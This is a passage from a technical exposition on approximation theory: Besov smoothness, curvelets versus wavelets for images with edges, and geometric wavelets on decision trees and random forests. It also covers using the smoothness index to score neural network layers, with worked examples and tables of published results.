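Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender construct a probability distribution on each Besov class under which almost every function is as hard to encode as the worst case, as measured by the exponent s/d. For any coding method and any exponent r greater than s/d, the functions whose error falls like R^(−r) have total probability zero. The same distribution works for every coding method.

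The proof uses the fact that a decoder given R bits can produce at most 2^R different functions. The distribution is spread so thinly that, for small ε, the functions within ε of any one output have probability at most 2^(−c·ε^(−1/r)), where c is a constant. The probability of describing a random function to within ε is therefore at most 2^(R − c·ε^(−1/r)). If R falls 100 bits short of c·ε^(−1/r), the chance of success is at most 2^(−100).

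The same bound applies to neural networks with rounded weights. To approximate a typical function to within ε, the number of nonzero weights must grow at least about as fast as ε^(−d/s). Networks built from max(a, 0) achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. The bound requires rounding because, with a suitable nonlinear function and unrestricted weights, a two-layer network with a fixed number of neurons can approximate any function arbitrarily well. This is the same loophole as in the list of step functions, except that the information is now in the digits of the weights.

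Which functions are typical depends on the distribution they are drawn from. *Besov Regularity of Random Wavelet Series* (Horst, Jahn and Voigtlaender, 2024) studies functions whose wavelet coefficients are independent random numbers multiplied by a factor that depends on scale. If the coefficients at scale j have size about 2^(−j(s₀+d/2)), the function has Besov smoothness s in L_p for every s below s₀. This threshold is the same for every p, apart from a condition on how the function decays far from the origin.

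A random function of this kind is about equally rough everywhere, so choosing its wavelets individually gives no better exponent than taking them in order of scale. Choosing them individually does improve the exponent for a function with a few jumps, because its smoothness increases as p falls. Images with clean edges, the main test case for comparing dictionaries, are atypical in the same way.

### Images with curved edges

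The standard model of such an image is two smooth regions separated by a smooth curve, the simplest example being a white disc on a black background. Candès and Donoho compare four kinds of building block for these images. They give squared errors, and the table lists their root-mean-square equivalents.

| Building blocks | Error with n terms | Factor in terms to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | n^(−1/4) | 16 |
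| Wavelets | n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Triangles fitted to the edge | n^(−1) | 2 |
| Curvelets | n^(−1)·(log n)^(3/2) | slightly more than 2 |

Wavelets do worse than triangles here even though they achieve the best exponent for Besov classes. A Besov class that contains the disc also contains images whose fine detail is scattered over the whole square. Wavelets need about as many terms for the disc as for the same amount of scattered detail, because they don't use the fact that neighbouring pieces of the edge line up.

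We can use that fact when approximating with triangles. A regular polygon with 64 sides inscribed in a disc of radius 0.4 misses an area of about 0.00081, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.028. Adding 64 thin triangles turns it into a polygon with 128 sides and halves the error to 0.014. The triangles can be thin because the gap between a chord of length ℓ and the curve shrinks roughly in proportion to ℓ².

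Curvelets use the same geometry in a fixed dictionary. They resemble brush strokes of many sizes, positions and directions, each about as wide as the square of its length. *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations* (Kutyniok, Lemvig and Lim, 2011) explains that a curve of bounded curvature stays within about ℓ² of its tangent over a length ℓ, so a curvelet of these proportions can follow it.

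About 2^j strokes of length 2^(−j) cover the edge, and their coefficients have size about 2^(−3j/2). The nth largest coefficient is then about n^(−3/2), which corresponds to a smoothness index of 1. This calculation assumes that each piece of the edge needs only a fixed number of curvelets, which is only approximately true. The full proof gives the extra logarithm. Candès and Donoho report that many researchers had expected that only building blocks adapted to each image could achieve such a rate.

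No dictionary searched to polynomial depth can achieve an exponent above 1 for the whole class. A disc with m small bumps around its edge shows why. Each bump is about 1/m wide, and the curvature limit restricts its height to about 1/m², so its area is about m^(−3). Including or omitting each bump gives 2^m different images. Any method limited to m/3 bits per description must get a fixed fraction of the bumps wrong for at least one of these images. The wrong area is then of order m^(−2), which makes the root-mean-square error of order 1/m.

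Grohs, Keiper and colleagues extend the result to rougher edges. For edges of smoothness β between 1 and 2, the exponent is at most β/2. Curvelets whose width is about their length to the power β achieve this bound up to logarithmic factors.

In d dimensions, the corresponding limit for smooth boundaries is 1/(d − 1), twice the wavelet exponent. Kutyniok and colleagues state the result for two and three dimensions and note that the proof extends to higher ones. In 100 dimensions, the limit is about 0.01, so even the best dictionary needs an enormous number of terms for the worst boundaries. This is mainly because so many different boundaries are possible.

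Changing the dictionary can also reverse which of two functions is simpler. One example is the disc and a random texture in the plane, drawn from the distribution of Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender for Besov smoothness 1.5. With sufficiently smooth wavelets, the texture is simpler, with an exponent of 0.75 against 0.5 for the disc. With curvelets, the disc is simpler, because its exponent rises to 1, ignoring logarithms, while the texture's almost surely cannot exceed 0.75 under any coding method.

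### Short programs

Kolmogorov complexity, a different measure of simplicity, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. It applies to a single object, whereas metric entropy applies to a class. Changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. Changing the dictionary can affect sparsity much more.

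A pseudorandom pattern takes only a few lines of code to generate but many Haar wavelets to approximate. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 2^20 cells, about a million, and a pseudorandom number generator labels each cell +1 or −1. Each of the 524,288 finest wavelets covers two cells, and its coefficient is zero only if their labels agree. About half of these coefficients are nonzero. The nonzero ones all have the same absolute size and together account for half of the function's total squared size, so reducing the mean-square error to 0.1 takes more than 200,000 wavelets. A function with a single jump from −1 to +1 at 1/3 reaches the same error with four wavelets and the constant.

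A simple repeating pattern can take just as many wavelets. If the labels alternate, all 524,288 of the finest coefficients are equal in size, and reaching the same error takes about 472,000 wavelets. Two sine waves would achieve the same error, and specifying each frequency takes about 21 bits. Using sine waves gives no such reduction for the pseudorandom labels.

Since the grid is finite, both labellings have finitely many nonzero Haar coefficients, so their transition index is 0 in the limit. The patterns are complex only over the range of terms that resolves the grid. A pattern that continues at every scale can have a low smoothness index and still have a short program. For example, if every wavelet at scale j has a coefficient of size 2^(−j(α+1/2)) and a pseudorandom sign, the smoothness index is α, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

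A sparse expansion does give a short program for an approximation to the function if a short program can generate the dictionary and the expansion was found by polynomial-depth search. Besides generating the dictionary, the program only needs to list the positions and rounded coefficients of the terms. An exact description may still be infinitely long. For example, if a function jumps from 0 to 1 at a randomly chosen point, recording that point exactly takes infinitely many digits, but about 2·log₂(1/ε) bits are enough for a root-mean-square error of ε.

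Kolmogorov complexity fits the intuition that anything produced by a short rule is simple, however irregular it looks, while wavelet sparsity fits the intuition that a simple function changes gradually or in only a few places, so its values at nearby points are good predictors of each other. The difference matters when only some values are known. If the generator is good, someone who sees half of the pseudorandom labels but doesn't know the seed (the number that starts the generator) has no practical way to predict the rest.

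Sparsity is also easier to calculate than Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute for every object. In an orthonormal basis, sorting the coefficients by magnitude gives the n-term errors. Neither measure accounts for computing time. DeVore notes that the number of parameters in an approximation may not reflect the work needed to find it, especially when the target function is the unknown solution of an equation.

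## How are wavelets built for data with thousands of features?

Haar wavelets suit a photograph because its pixels fill a two-dimensional grid. With 1,000 features, halving the range of each feature once divides the feature space into 2^1000 cells. If the training set has 50,000 samples, almost all of these cells are empty, and typically no two samples share one. The mean label in each occupied cell is then the label of a single sample, so one level of the grid is enough to memorise the data.

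Cutting one feature at a time in a fixed order doesn't help. Sixteen rounds of halving produce 65,536 cells, more than there are samples, but use only 16 of the 1,000 features. If the label depends only on feature 700, all of these cuts are wasted.

A decision tree chooses its cuts from the data, so its first cut can be on any feature. Its size depends on the number of samples, not the number of features. Erb (2021), in *Graph Wedgelets*, notes that a tree that splits N points until each is in its own cell has 2N − 1 cells, counting every level. For 50,000 samples, that is 99,999 cells.

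### Geometric wavelets

In the 1990s, David Donoho's *CART and Best-Ortho-Basis* connected decision trees with Haar bases, for trees that cut every cell at its midpoint. *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (2026) proves that each cut in such a tree reduces the squared error by the square of the matching Haar coefficient. Dekel and Leviatan's *Adaptive multivariate approximation using binary space partitions and geometric wavelets* (2005) allows cuts anywhere. Decision trees are called binary space partitions in computer graphics and image processing, where practitioners had used them widely without a rigorous justification.

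The construction starts with a box that contains all the data, usually the unit cube after rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary decision tree then divides the box into cells, with each cut chosen to minimise the sum of squared errors on its two sides. A cut can in principle be any flat surface through the cell. With many features, searching all such surfaces takes too much computation, so practical versions usually cut on one feature at a time.

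Let Ω be a cell, Ω′ one of the two cells cut from it, and E the mean label in a cell. The geometric wavelet of Ω′ is the function

ψ_Ω′(x) = E_Ω′ − E_Ω for x in Ω′, and 0 elsewhere.

It records how the prediction changes on passing from the parent cell to the child. Its norm is

‖ψ_Ω′‖ = |E_Ω′ − E_Ω| · √|Ω′|,

where |Ω′| is the volume of the child cell. The starting box has no parent, so its wavelet is simply the overall mean.

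Adding the wavelets of all the cells that contain a point x recovers the function at x. Each wavelet subtracts the parent cell's mean and adds the child's, so the intermediate means cancel and the sum is the function's mean over the smallest cell containing x. If the tree keeps growing and the cells around every point shrink to zero diameter, the sum converges to the function. A low-degree polynomial can also replace the mean in each cell.

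With several classes, each label has to become a point in space. Elisha and Dekel place the classes at the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four), so all pairs are equally far apart. The lists of 0s and 1s that Ben-Shaul and Dekel use are also equally far apart, so the choice between the two encodings only rescales the norms.

### Eight points worked by hand

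Suppose a dataset has eight points in the unit square. The three points at (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9) have label 1. The five points at (0.1, 0.85), (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.3), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2) have label 0. The mean label is 0.375, and the sum of squared errors around it is 1.875.

Each axis has seven gaps between neighbouring points, so there are 14 possible cuts. The best is at x = 0.5, which reduces the sum of squared errors to 0.75. The second best, at x = 0.75, leaves 0.83, and no horizontal cut leaves less than 1.2. After the cut at x = 0.5, the left half contains only zeros. In the right half, a cut at y = 0.4 separates the remaining 0 from the three 1s and reduces the error to zero.

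| Cell | Points | Mean label | Parent's mean | Volume | Value of the wavelet | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.265 |
| Right half | 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | +0.375 | 0.265 |
| Right half, below y = 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2 | −0.75 | 0.335 |
| Right half, above y = 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | +0.25 | 0.137 |

At a point in the upper right cell, the wavelets add up to 0.375 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 1. In the lower right cell, they add up to 0.375 + 0.375 − 0.75 = 0. The τ-sparsity of the four norms is 1.00 for τ = 1 and 3.92 for τ = 1/2. Any further cut would separate points with equal labels, so its wavelets would have norm zero.

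Elisha and Dekel (2016), in *Wavelet decompositions of Random Forests*, prove that choosing the cut that minimises the variance is the same as choosing the cut that maximises the sum of the squared norms of the two new wavelets, provided that the norms use the number of points in a cell instead of its volume. For the cut at x = 0.5, the sum is 4 × 0.375² + 4 × 0.375² = 1.125, which equals the drop in variance from 1.875 to 0.75. Volumes and point counts give proportional squared norms only when the points fill the space evenly. In this example they don't, because the lower right cell has one fifth of the volume but one eighth of the points.

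Unlike Haar wavelets, geometric wavelets are not orthogonal, so keeping the n largest does not always give the best n-term approximation. In the example, approximating the tree's function by the overall mean gives a mean-square error of 0.216. Adding the wavelet with the largest norm changes the prediction in the lower right cell from 0.375 to −0.375. The true value there is 0, so the error stays at 0.216. Adding the smaller wavelet of the left half instead would have reduced the error to 0.145. A separate theorem is needed to show that the error from keeping the n largest wavelets still falls at the expected rate.

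Combining the two wavelets of each cut into one function restores orthogonality. *Wavelet Tree Ensembles for Triangulable Manifolds* (Luo, Horiguchi and Ma, 2026) uses this version, called the unbalanced Haar wavelet. If a cut separates a points from b points, its coefficient is √(ab/(a + b)) times the difference between the two means. In the example, the squared coefficients are 1.125 and 0.75, which add up to the original 1.875. These functions are orthonormal when averages are taken over the data points, so the link between sorted coefficients and n-term error holds exactly.

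A dictionary that depends on the function can make the function look simpler than it is, as including the function itself in the dictionary would. The number of possible cuts limits this effect. With 1,000 features and 50,000 samples, there are about 50 million possible cuts, so recording one takes about 26 bits.

On images, the extra freedom can outweigh this drawback. *Wavelets decomposition of Random Forest* (Elisha, 2017) shows a picture approximated with 2,048 geometric wavelets and with 4,096 classical ones. The geometric version's mean-square error is about 38% lower. Classical wavelets have no cuts to store, though, so comparing the number of terms favors the geometric version. In *Image coding with geometric wavelets*, Alani, Averbuch and Dekel compared complete image coders, counting every stored bit, and found their method competitive with leading wavelet coders at low bit rates.

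### Random forests

The algorithm that builds a single tree fixes each cut before trying the next, and a small change in the data can alter the first cut and everything below it. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees. In a typical version, each tree uses a random 80% of the samples, and each cut may use only a random subset of about √d of the d features.

Elisha and Dekel extended geometric wavelets to forests in 2016. A forest of J trees predicts the average of the trees' predictions, so its prediction is the sum of all the trees' wavelets, divided by J. They rank all these wavelets together by norm and keep the n largest. Conventional pruning limits the depth of every tree or discards whole trees, whereas this method can keep a deep cell from one tree and only shallow cells from another.

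The number n is chosen using samples that were not used to grow the trees. On a dataset of red wines that tasters scored for quality, ten trees produced about 3,500 wavelets. Elisha and Dekel added them in order of norm and stopped where the error on the held-out wines was smallest.

### Tests on noisy labels

A wrong label in a region of correct ones leads a tree to cut out a tiny cell around it. Few points lie in this cell, so its wavelet has a small norm and comes late in the sorted list. Luo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit for their orthogonal version, which is that the part of the error due to noise grows with the number of coefficients kept, whereas in an ordinary regression tree it grows with the number of final cells.

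Elisha and Dekel tested the idea on Spirals, a standard problem whose classes wind around each other. They replaced 20% of the labels at random and compared three forests of 1,000 trees. The limited forest in the table stops cutting at a minimum cell size of five points.

| Labels | Wavelet selection | Ordinary forest | Forest with limited cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% errors | 14.4% | 15.9% |
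| 20% replaced at random | 13.9% | 17.8% | 22.7% |

The noise raised the wavelet method's error by 1.7 percentage points, the ordinary forest's by 3.4 and that of the forest with limited cells by 6.8. The limited forest had the highest error even with the original labels, since the narrow arms of a spiral need small cells.

In predicting wine quality, the wavelet method had a mean-square error of 0.36, compared with 0.39 to 0.59 for nine variants of random forests. The random forest figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may explain part of the small gap between the wavelet method and the best variant. When Elisha and Dekel added each hand's identification number as a useless feature to a dataset of poker hands, the wavelet method's advantage over an ordinary forest grew.

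Dekel, Elisha and Morgan (2018), in *Wavelet Decomposition of Gradient Boosting*, applied the same selection to boosted trees, where each tree predicts the error left by its predecessors. They tested it on 44 datasets in which one class is rare, scoring each model by the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. On the glass1 dataset, their method scored 0.816, compared with 0.763 for the best of three rival methods. They attribute the gains to deep trees, which can isolate rare cases, combined with a selection rule that doesn't penalise depth.

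### Tests on pruning

To test compression, Elisha and Dekel grew 100 trees on each of 12 datasets and counted how many cells each method needed to reach a given error. They also estimated each dataset's smoothness index α by fitting a power law to the error of the n-term approximation. The table shows results for seven of the datasets, with the better of two rival pruning methods for comparison.

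| Dataset | Estimated α | Cells, rival pruning | Cells, wavelet selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record linkage | 0.99 | 123 | 6 | 20.5 |
| CT slice | 0.51 | 76,396 | 5,141 | 14.9 |
| Balanced scale | 0.34 | 185 | 55 | 3.4 |
| California housing | 0.20 | 65,436 | 7,292 | 9.0 |
| Parkinson | 0.11 | 103,822 | 20,947 | 5.0 |
| Wine quality | 0.07 | 36,439 | 29,089 | 1.3 |
| Year prediction | 0.02 | 10,657,799 | 9,300,284 | 1.1 |

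The wavelet method needed fewer cells on all 12 datasets. These counts include the parents of every selected cell, because a program needs them to find the cell in the tree. In Elisha's talk, the count for the Magic Gamma dataset is 823 selected cells and 1,657 cells in total.

The comparison gives wavelets an advantage because the other two methods can only remove whole trees. On record linkage, both reduced the forest to one tree of 123 cells and could not shrink it further. Comparing wavelets with a method that also trims branches would have been a harder test.

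Datasets with a higher α generally allowed more compression. Across all 12, the rank correlation between α and the ratio in the last column is about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some correlation is inevitable, since α measures how quickly the wavelet error falls as terms are added. The result still shows that the fitted α is useful in a practical task and that it varies widely across real datasets.

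### Tests on feature importance

The norms also indicate which features matter. For each feature, Elisha and Dekel add up the norms of all wavelets whose cells come from cuts on that feature, and divide by the number of trees. Adding the squared norms instead would reproduce a standard measure, the total reduction in variance due to the feature. They prefer plain norms because the sum of the norms of a set of wavelets bounds the error from leaving those wavelets out.

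The standard measure can favour useless features that take many values, because they can be cut in many places. In one test with 120 samples, the label depended on a feature with two values, but the standard measure ranked a feature of continuous random noise above it. The noise had produced many small wavelets, while the two-valued feature had produced a few large ones, so dropping every wavelet below a threshold could correct the ranking.

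The same paper includes a calculation of how much the norms can differ. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and one feature reveals it. With m samples, the cut on that feature produces wavelets with a squared norm of about m/8, or 125 for 1,000 samples. For a cut on an unrelated feature, the squared norm is at most about 11, with 99% confidence. This bound applies to one cut fixed in advance, whereas a tree searches for the best cut. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate cuts, so allowing for a million of them raises it only to about 38.

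On the red wines, the three highest-ranked features were alcohol, volatile acidity and sulphates. Elisha and Dekel then grew a forest for each of the 165 possible sets of three features, and the forest using these three had the smallest error. On the Parkinson dataset, the first three features their method selected also gave better predictions than the features selected by the standard measures. However, the wavelet method made the predictions from its own features, while an ordinary forest made them from the others, so the improvement could come from the prediction method as well as from the choice of features.

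### Besov smoothness on a tree

On an adaptive tree, the cells take the place of the dyadic cubes that supply the scales of a classical Besov space. For error measured in mean square, with 1/τ = α + 1/2, the Besov size of f on a tree is

|f|_B = ( Σ ( |Ω|^(−α) · ω_r(f, Ω)_τ )^τ )^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all cells Ω. The factor ω_r(f, Ω)_τ is the modulus of smoothness within the cell, for steps up to 1/r of the cell's diameter. The index of f on the tree is the largest α for which this sum is finite.

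The factor |Ω|^(−α) makes variation in small cells count more. A cube with side ℓ in d dimensions has volume ℓ^d, so the factor equals ℓ^(−dα). The exponent α is therefore smoothness divided by dimension, as in the wavelet rate s/d. If the tree cuts each cell at its midpoint, taking the features in turn, the definition gives the classical Besov spaces.

Dekel and Leviatan proved that, for a single tree whose cells meet mild conditions, the smoothness measure |f|_B and the τ-sparsity of the geometric wavelets agree up to constant factors. The τ-sparsity can therefore be used to measure smoothness, and computing it requires only the means and volumes of the cells.

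Both quantities depend on the tree as well as the function, so a badly chosen tree can make a simple function look complex. To remove this dependence, Erb defines the smoothness of a function as the smallest value over all balanced trees, and calls a tree "near best" if its τ-sparsity is within a constant factor of the minimum. Finding the best tree is NP-hard in general. Elisha and Dekel instead average over the trees of a forest, so their index still depends on the forest.

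### The bound on the n-term error

For forests, Elisha and Dekel's 2016 theorem bounds the error of the approximation fₙ that keeps the n largest wavelets:

‖f − fₙ‖ ≤ C · J · n^(−α) · N_τ(f, F), with 1/τ = α + 1/2.

Here N_τ(f, F), the τ-sparsity of the forest F, is the τ-sparsity of all its wavelets together, divided by J. The number of trees affects the size of the bound but not the exponent.

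The theorem requires a constant ρ below 1 such that no child cell has more than a fraction ρ of its parent's volume. The two children fill the parent, so each must also have at least a fraction 1 − ρ. In the example with eight points, the fractions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so ρ = 0.6 is enough. For a forest, the rule also applies across trees, so if a cell overlaps a cell one level up in another tree, it may have at most a fraction ρ of that cell's volume.

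The rule that each nested cell must be smaller than the last by at least a factor ρ makes up for the wavelets not being orthogonal. The sum of 100 orthogonal functions, each with norm 1, has norm 10. But wavelets with norm 1 on 100 nested cells of almost equal volume could all have the same sign, and their sum could then have a norm close to 100. The rule prevents this by limiting how much the nested wavelets overlap.

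To make this precise, the proof bounds the sum of √(|Ω′|/|Ω|) over all cells Ω of one tree that contain a given cell Ω′. The ratios |Ω′|/|Ω| are at most 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, so the sum is at most 1/(1 − √ρ). The sum of k wavelets, each of norm at most L, therefore has norm at most a constant times L·√k, as it would if the wavelets were orthogonal. The proof then groups the omitted wavelets by norm, halving the norm from one group to the next. The τ-sparsity limits the number of wavelets in each group, and adding the bounds for all the groups gives the rate n^(−α).

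The constant gets worse quickly as the cuts become more lopsided. The sum of ratios is at most 3.4 for ρ = 0.5, 19 for ρ = 0.9 and 200 for ρ = 0.99.

Elisha and Dekel proved that, for forests, a finite τ-sparsity guarantees a rapidly falling error. They didn't prove the converse, that a rapidly falling error implies a finite τ-sparsity, although both directions hold for classical wavelets.

### Constants that do not depend on dimension

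The constants in the 2016 results may depend on the number of features, which is a problem when comparing functions on spaces of different dimensions, such as the layers of a network. In 2017, Elisha and Dekel removed this dependence for trees that predict a constant in each cell.

The dimension enters the error bound where the proof compares a wavelet's largest absolute value with its norm. If a wavelet is constant on a cell Ω, its largest absolute value is its norm divided by √|Ω| in any dimension. For sloping functions, the ratio of largest value to root-mean-square size can grow with the dimension. For example, the sum of (xᵢ − 1/2) over all d coordinates of the unit cube has a largest value √(3d) times its root-mean-square size, which is a factor of 1.7 in one dimension and 55 in 1,000 dimensions.

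The equivalence between smoothness and τ-sparsity needs another change. Elisha and Dekel replace the largest difference within a cell by the average deviation from the cell's mean,

w(f, Ω)_τ = (∫_Ω |f(x) − E_Ω|^τ dx)^(1/τ).

With this version, the constants depend on α, τ and ρ but not on the number of features.

We can compare the smoothness with the sum of the wavelet norms for the rectangle from the eight-point example. The function f is 1 where x is above 0.5 and y is above 0.4, and 0 elsewhere, and we use its exact means instead of the sample means. For τ = 1 and α = 1/2, only the whole square and its right half contribute to the smoothness, adding 0.42 and 0.34 for a total of 0.76. The norms of the four wavelets add up to 0.91.

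A related lemma shows that appending any number of zeros to every feature vector does not change the τ-sparsity if the cuts stay the same. Each extra feature extends every cell by a side of length 1, which does not change its volume, and the mean labels also stay the same. For example, a cell of area 0.3 in the plane still has volume 0.3 with 9,998 zeros appended. The lemma applies only to added features that the trees never cut.

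The index depends on dimension even when the constants do not. A class with a smooth curved boundary in d dimensions has index 1/(2(d − 1)) on a dyadic tree. Elisha and Dekel add that adaptive trees with cuts along the axes cannot do much better in general.

Adaptive trees can do much better than dyadic trees when most features are irrelevant. Elisha and Dekel sampled points in the plane, labelled them by whether they lay inside a disc, and estimated an index of 0.51, close to the theoretical 0.5. When they added eight features of random noise to a dataset of 10,000 points, the estimate was again 0.51. In ten dimensions the disc becomes a cylinder with a nine-dimensional boundary, so a dyadic tree that cuts every feature in turn would give an index of 1/18 (about 0.056).

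### Functions that are constant on boxes

Suppose a function is constant on each of K separate boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and 0 elsewhere. A box in d dimensions has 2d faces, so a tree that cuts along the faces can turn every box into a cell or a union of cells with at most 2d cuts per box. The function is then constant on every cell, so any further split produces children with the same mean as their parent, and every further wavelet is zero.

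Only finitely many wavelets are left, so the sum of the τ-th powers of their norms is finite for every τ above 0. The transition index τ* is therefore 0, and since α = 1/τ* − 1/2, the smoothness index α is infinite. The jumps at the edges of the boxes don't lower the index, because a finite number of cuts removes them all. Elisha and Dekel prove the same for polynomials on boxes, if the tree fits polynomials of at least the same degree.

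A function can have an infinite index and still need many terms. Ten boxes in 1,000 dimensions may need up to 20,000 cuts, but the index is infinite whenever the number of cuts is finite. The labels of any finite dataset therefore also have an infinite index, provided identical points have the same label, because each point can have its own box. A useful estimate must therefore come from how fast the error falls over a limited range of terms, as with images.

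The lemma guarantees that a suitable tree exists, but a greedy algorithm may not find it directly. Suppose the label is 1 in the upper left and lower right quarters of a square and 0 in the other two. Every vertical or horizontal cut leaves a mean of 1/2 on both sides, so no first cut reduces the variance. An algorithm that stops when it finds no improvement would predict 1/2 everywhere. An algorithm that makes a vertical cut anyway, say at x = 0.3, can then separate the labels on the left side completely with a horizontal cut at y = 0.5.

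## How is a layer of a neural network scored?

To score layer k of a network, Elisha and Dekel estimate the smoothness index of f_k, the function that maps the layer's features to the correct labels. They run the training images through the network to get samples of f_k.

### From a layer to a function

One of their networks classifies CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has two convolution layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by two ordinary layers. Layer 0 is the image, with its rows of pixels joined into one vector. For a convolution layer, they record the values after applying the filters, the nonlinear function and pooling, which merges neighbouring values.

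| k | Layer | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pixels (24 by 24, three colours) | 1,728 |
| 1 | First convolution layer | 9,216 |
| 2 | Second convolution layer | 2,304 |
| 3 | First ordinary layer | 384 |
| 4 | Second ordinary layer | 192 |

The same 50,000 training images give 50,000 samples of each of the five functions. Elisha and Dekel rescale the features to run from 0 to 1, so f₄ is a function on the unit cube in 192 dimensions. They represent the ten labels as the corners of a simplex in nine dimensions, whereas Ben-Shaul and Dekel use one-hot codes, which are lists of 0s and 1s.

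Rescaling is necessary because the norm of a geometric wavelet is proportional to the square root of a cell's volume. If all 192 features ran from 0 to 2, the starting box would have volume 2^192, and every norm would be 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) times larger than after rescaling. Rescaling gives the box volume 1 at every layer. Elisha and Dekel rely on this, and on error bounds whose constants don't depend on dimension, to compare layers of very different sizes.

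The function f_k maps the features at layer k to the correct labels, whereas the rest of the network maps them to its own output. From the last hidden layer, a typical classifier computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. This step has the same simple form however accurate the network is. If the features don't separate cats from dogs well, the network's output can still be a simple function of them, while the correct labels are a complicated one. Scoring the correct labels therefore tests the quality of the features.

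This approach also avoids describing every function that a network can represent. Ben Shaul and Dekel (2024), in *Sparse Besov Space Analysis of Representations in Machine Learning*, note that classical smoothness spaces cannot characterise the functions that deep networks approximate well. Their survey instead tracks the sparsity of the labels, as a function of the features, from layer to layer during and after training. Computing the score requires only the training set.

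### Grouped classes and mixed classes

The case for the method depends on the claim that a layer makes f_k sparse when it gathers each class into its own region. To see why, suppose a layer has one feature, and 1,024 images, half cats and half dogs, are spread evenly along it. The labels are one-hot, and the tree cuts every cell at its midpoint.

If all the cats lie below 0.5 and all the dogs above, the first cut separates them. The two wavelets from that cut each have norm 0.5, and all later wavelets are zero.

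If cats and dogs alternate along the feature, the first nine rounds of cuts don't change the means, because every cell still holds equal numbers of both. The tenth round puts each image in its own cell, which changes the means and produces 1,024 wavelets, each of norm 0.022.

The squared norms add up to 0.5 in both cases, because both trees end up explaining the same variation in the labels. But with τ = 1, the τ-sparsity is 1 for the grouped layer and about 22.6 for the mixed one. The mixed layer's value is larger because its variation is spread over many small wavelets near the bottom of the tree, whereas the grouped layer's is in a few large ones near the top.

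### Fitting a line to the errors

Elisha and Dekel estimate the index of f_k from the speed at which the error falls. The procedure has three steps.

1. Grow a random forest on the samples of f_k and sort all its wavelets by norm, from largest to smallest.
2. For a range of values of n, add up the n largest wavelets and compute the root-mean-square distance σₙ between this sum and the correct labels, over the training images.
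3. Plot log σₙ against log n and fit a straight line by least squares.

The fitted line corresponds to the model σₙ ≈ c_k·n^(−α_k), so its slope is −α_k. The constant c_k absorbs the number of trees, the Besov size of f_k, and the scale of the labels. For example, multiplying every label by 10 multiplies every error by 10, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

The fit uses only the first 1,000 wavelets, because beyond some point further wavelets mostly fit the peculiarities of individual training images and would distort the slope. Elisha and Dekel sometimes choose the cut-off with held-out samples, but they fix it at 1,000 in advance when they want to judge a network from its training data alone. To save time, they compute the error only at every tenth value of n, so the line is fitted to 100 points. They still describe the computation as heavy, since each layer needs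 its own forest, sorted list and sequence of errors.

In an earlier version of the fit, from 2016, Elisha and Dekel fitted each tree separately and averaged the resulting exponents, which they found somewhat more robust. They set the power law's constant equal to the error with one wavelet, then chose the exponent that made the area under the power law match the sum of the measured errors. On datasets of red wines and aerofoil measurements, the estimate settled after a fairly small number of trees.

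### Reading the steepness of a curve

One can also find the smoothness index, α = 1/τ* − 1/2, by estimating the transition index τ*, without computing any errors. Elisha and Dekel mentioned this method in 2016, describing it as a search for the τ at which the τ-sparsity becomes "infinite", but they used the error fit. The Sparsity Probe estimates τ* instead.

Ben-Shaul and Dekel grow three trees, each at most 15 levels deep, so each has at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^15 = 65,534 wavelets, not counting the overall mean. They calculate the τ-sparsity N_τ for many values of τ on a grid and treat the results as a curve, with τ on the horizontal axis.

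For a function with infinitely many wavelets, the curve would typically rise steeply as τ decreased to τ*, and it would have no finite values below τ*. For a finite tree, the curve is steep at small τ and flattens as τ grows, but it never becomes infinite. The probe therefore estimates τ* from the part of the curve that most resembles the steep rise in the infinite case. The estimate is the average of all values of τ at which the curve's direction is between 0.1 and 0.4 radians (about 6 to 23 degrees) from vertical.

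The lower limit of 0.1 is there because the power 1/τ grows without limit as τ approaches 0, so the curve becomes vertical for any tree with at least two nonzero wavelets. Choosing the steepest point would therefore always return the smallest τ on the grid.

The two angles correspond to slopes at which the curve falls by 9.97 and 2.37 units per unit of τ. The curve for the layer with grouped cats and dogs is N_τ = 2^(1/τ)/2, which has these slopes at τ = 0.42 and τ = 0.65. Averaging gives τ* ≈ 0.54 and a score of about 1.36. The mixed layer gets τ* ≈ 1.60 and a score of about 0.12, so the probe scores the grouped layer higher, as intended.

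### A finite tree has no transition

Both scores should be infinite under the definition, because a finite tree has only finitely many wavelets. This is true for every layer of every network, with any labels, including random ones. An estimate can distinguish layers only by measuring something other than the defined score, such as how the wavelet norms are distributed over a limited range.

The fitted value of α depends on the range of terms used. Suppose a tree has 16 orthogonal wavelets, each of norm 1/4. The error after n terms is √(1 − n/16), which is 0.97 after one term, 0.71 after eight, 0.25 after fifteen and exactly 0 after sixteen. A line fitted to the first eight points on logarithmic axes gives α ≈ 0.15, while one fitted to the first fifteen gives α ≈ 0.40. The scanned fingerprint had the same problem. Using the first 1,000 wavelets for every layer keeps the range the same, but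 the result is an average slope over that range.

The angle method doesn't need a cut-off in n, but it depends on the scale of the labels. The calculations below apply the published formula to invented trees and are in neither paper. They assume evenly spaced values of τ below 2, since the theory covers only those.

For the tree with 16 wavelets of norm 1/4,

N_τ = (16 · (1/4)^τ)^(1/τ) = 16^(1/τ)/4.

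The curve falls at a rate of (ln 16)·16^(1/τ)/(4τ²), which is 9.97 at τ = 1.023 and 2.37 at τ = 1.429. The values of τ between these two average 1.226, so the probe gives τ* ≈ 1.23 and α ≈ 0.32.

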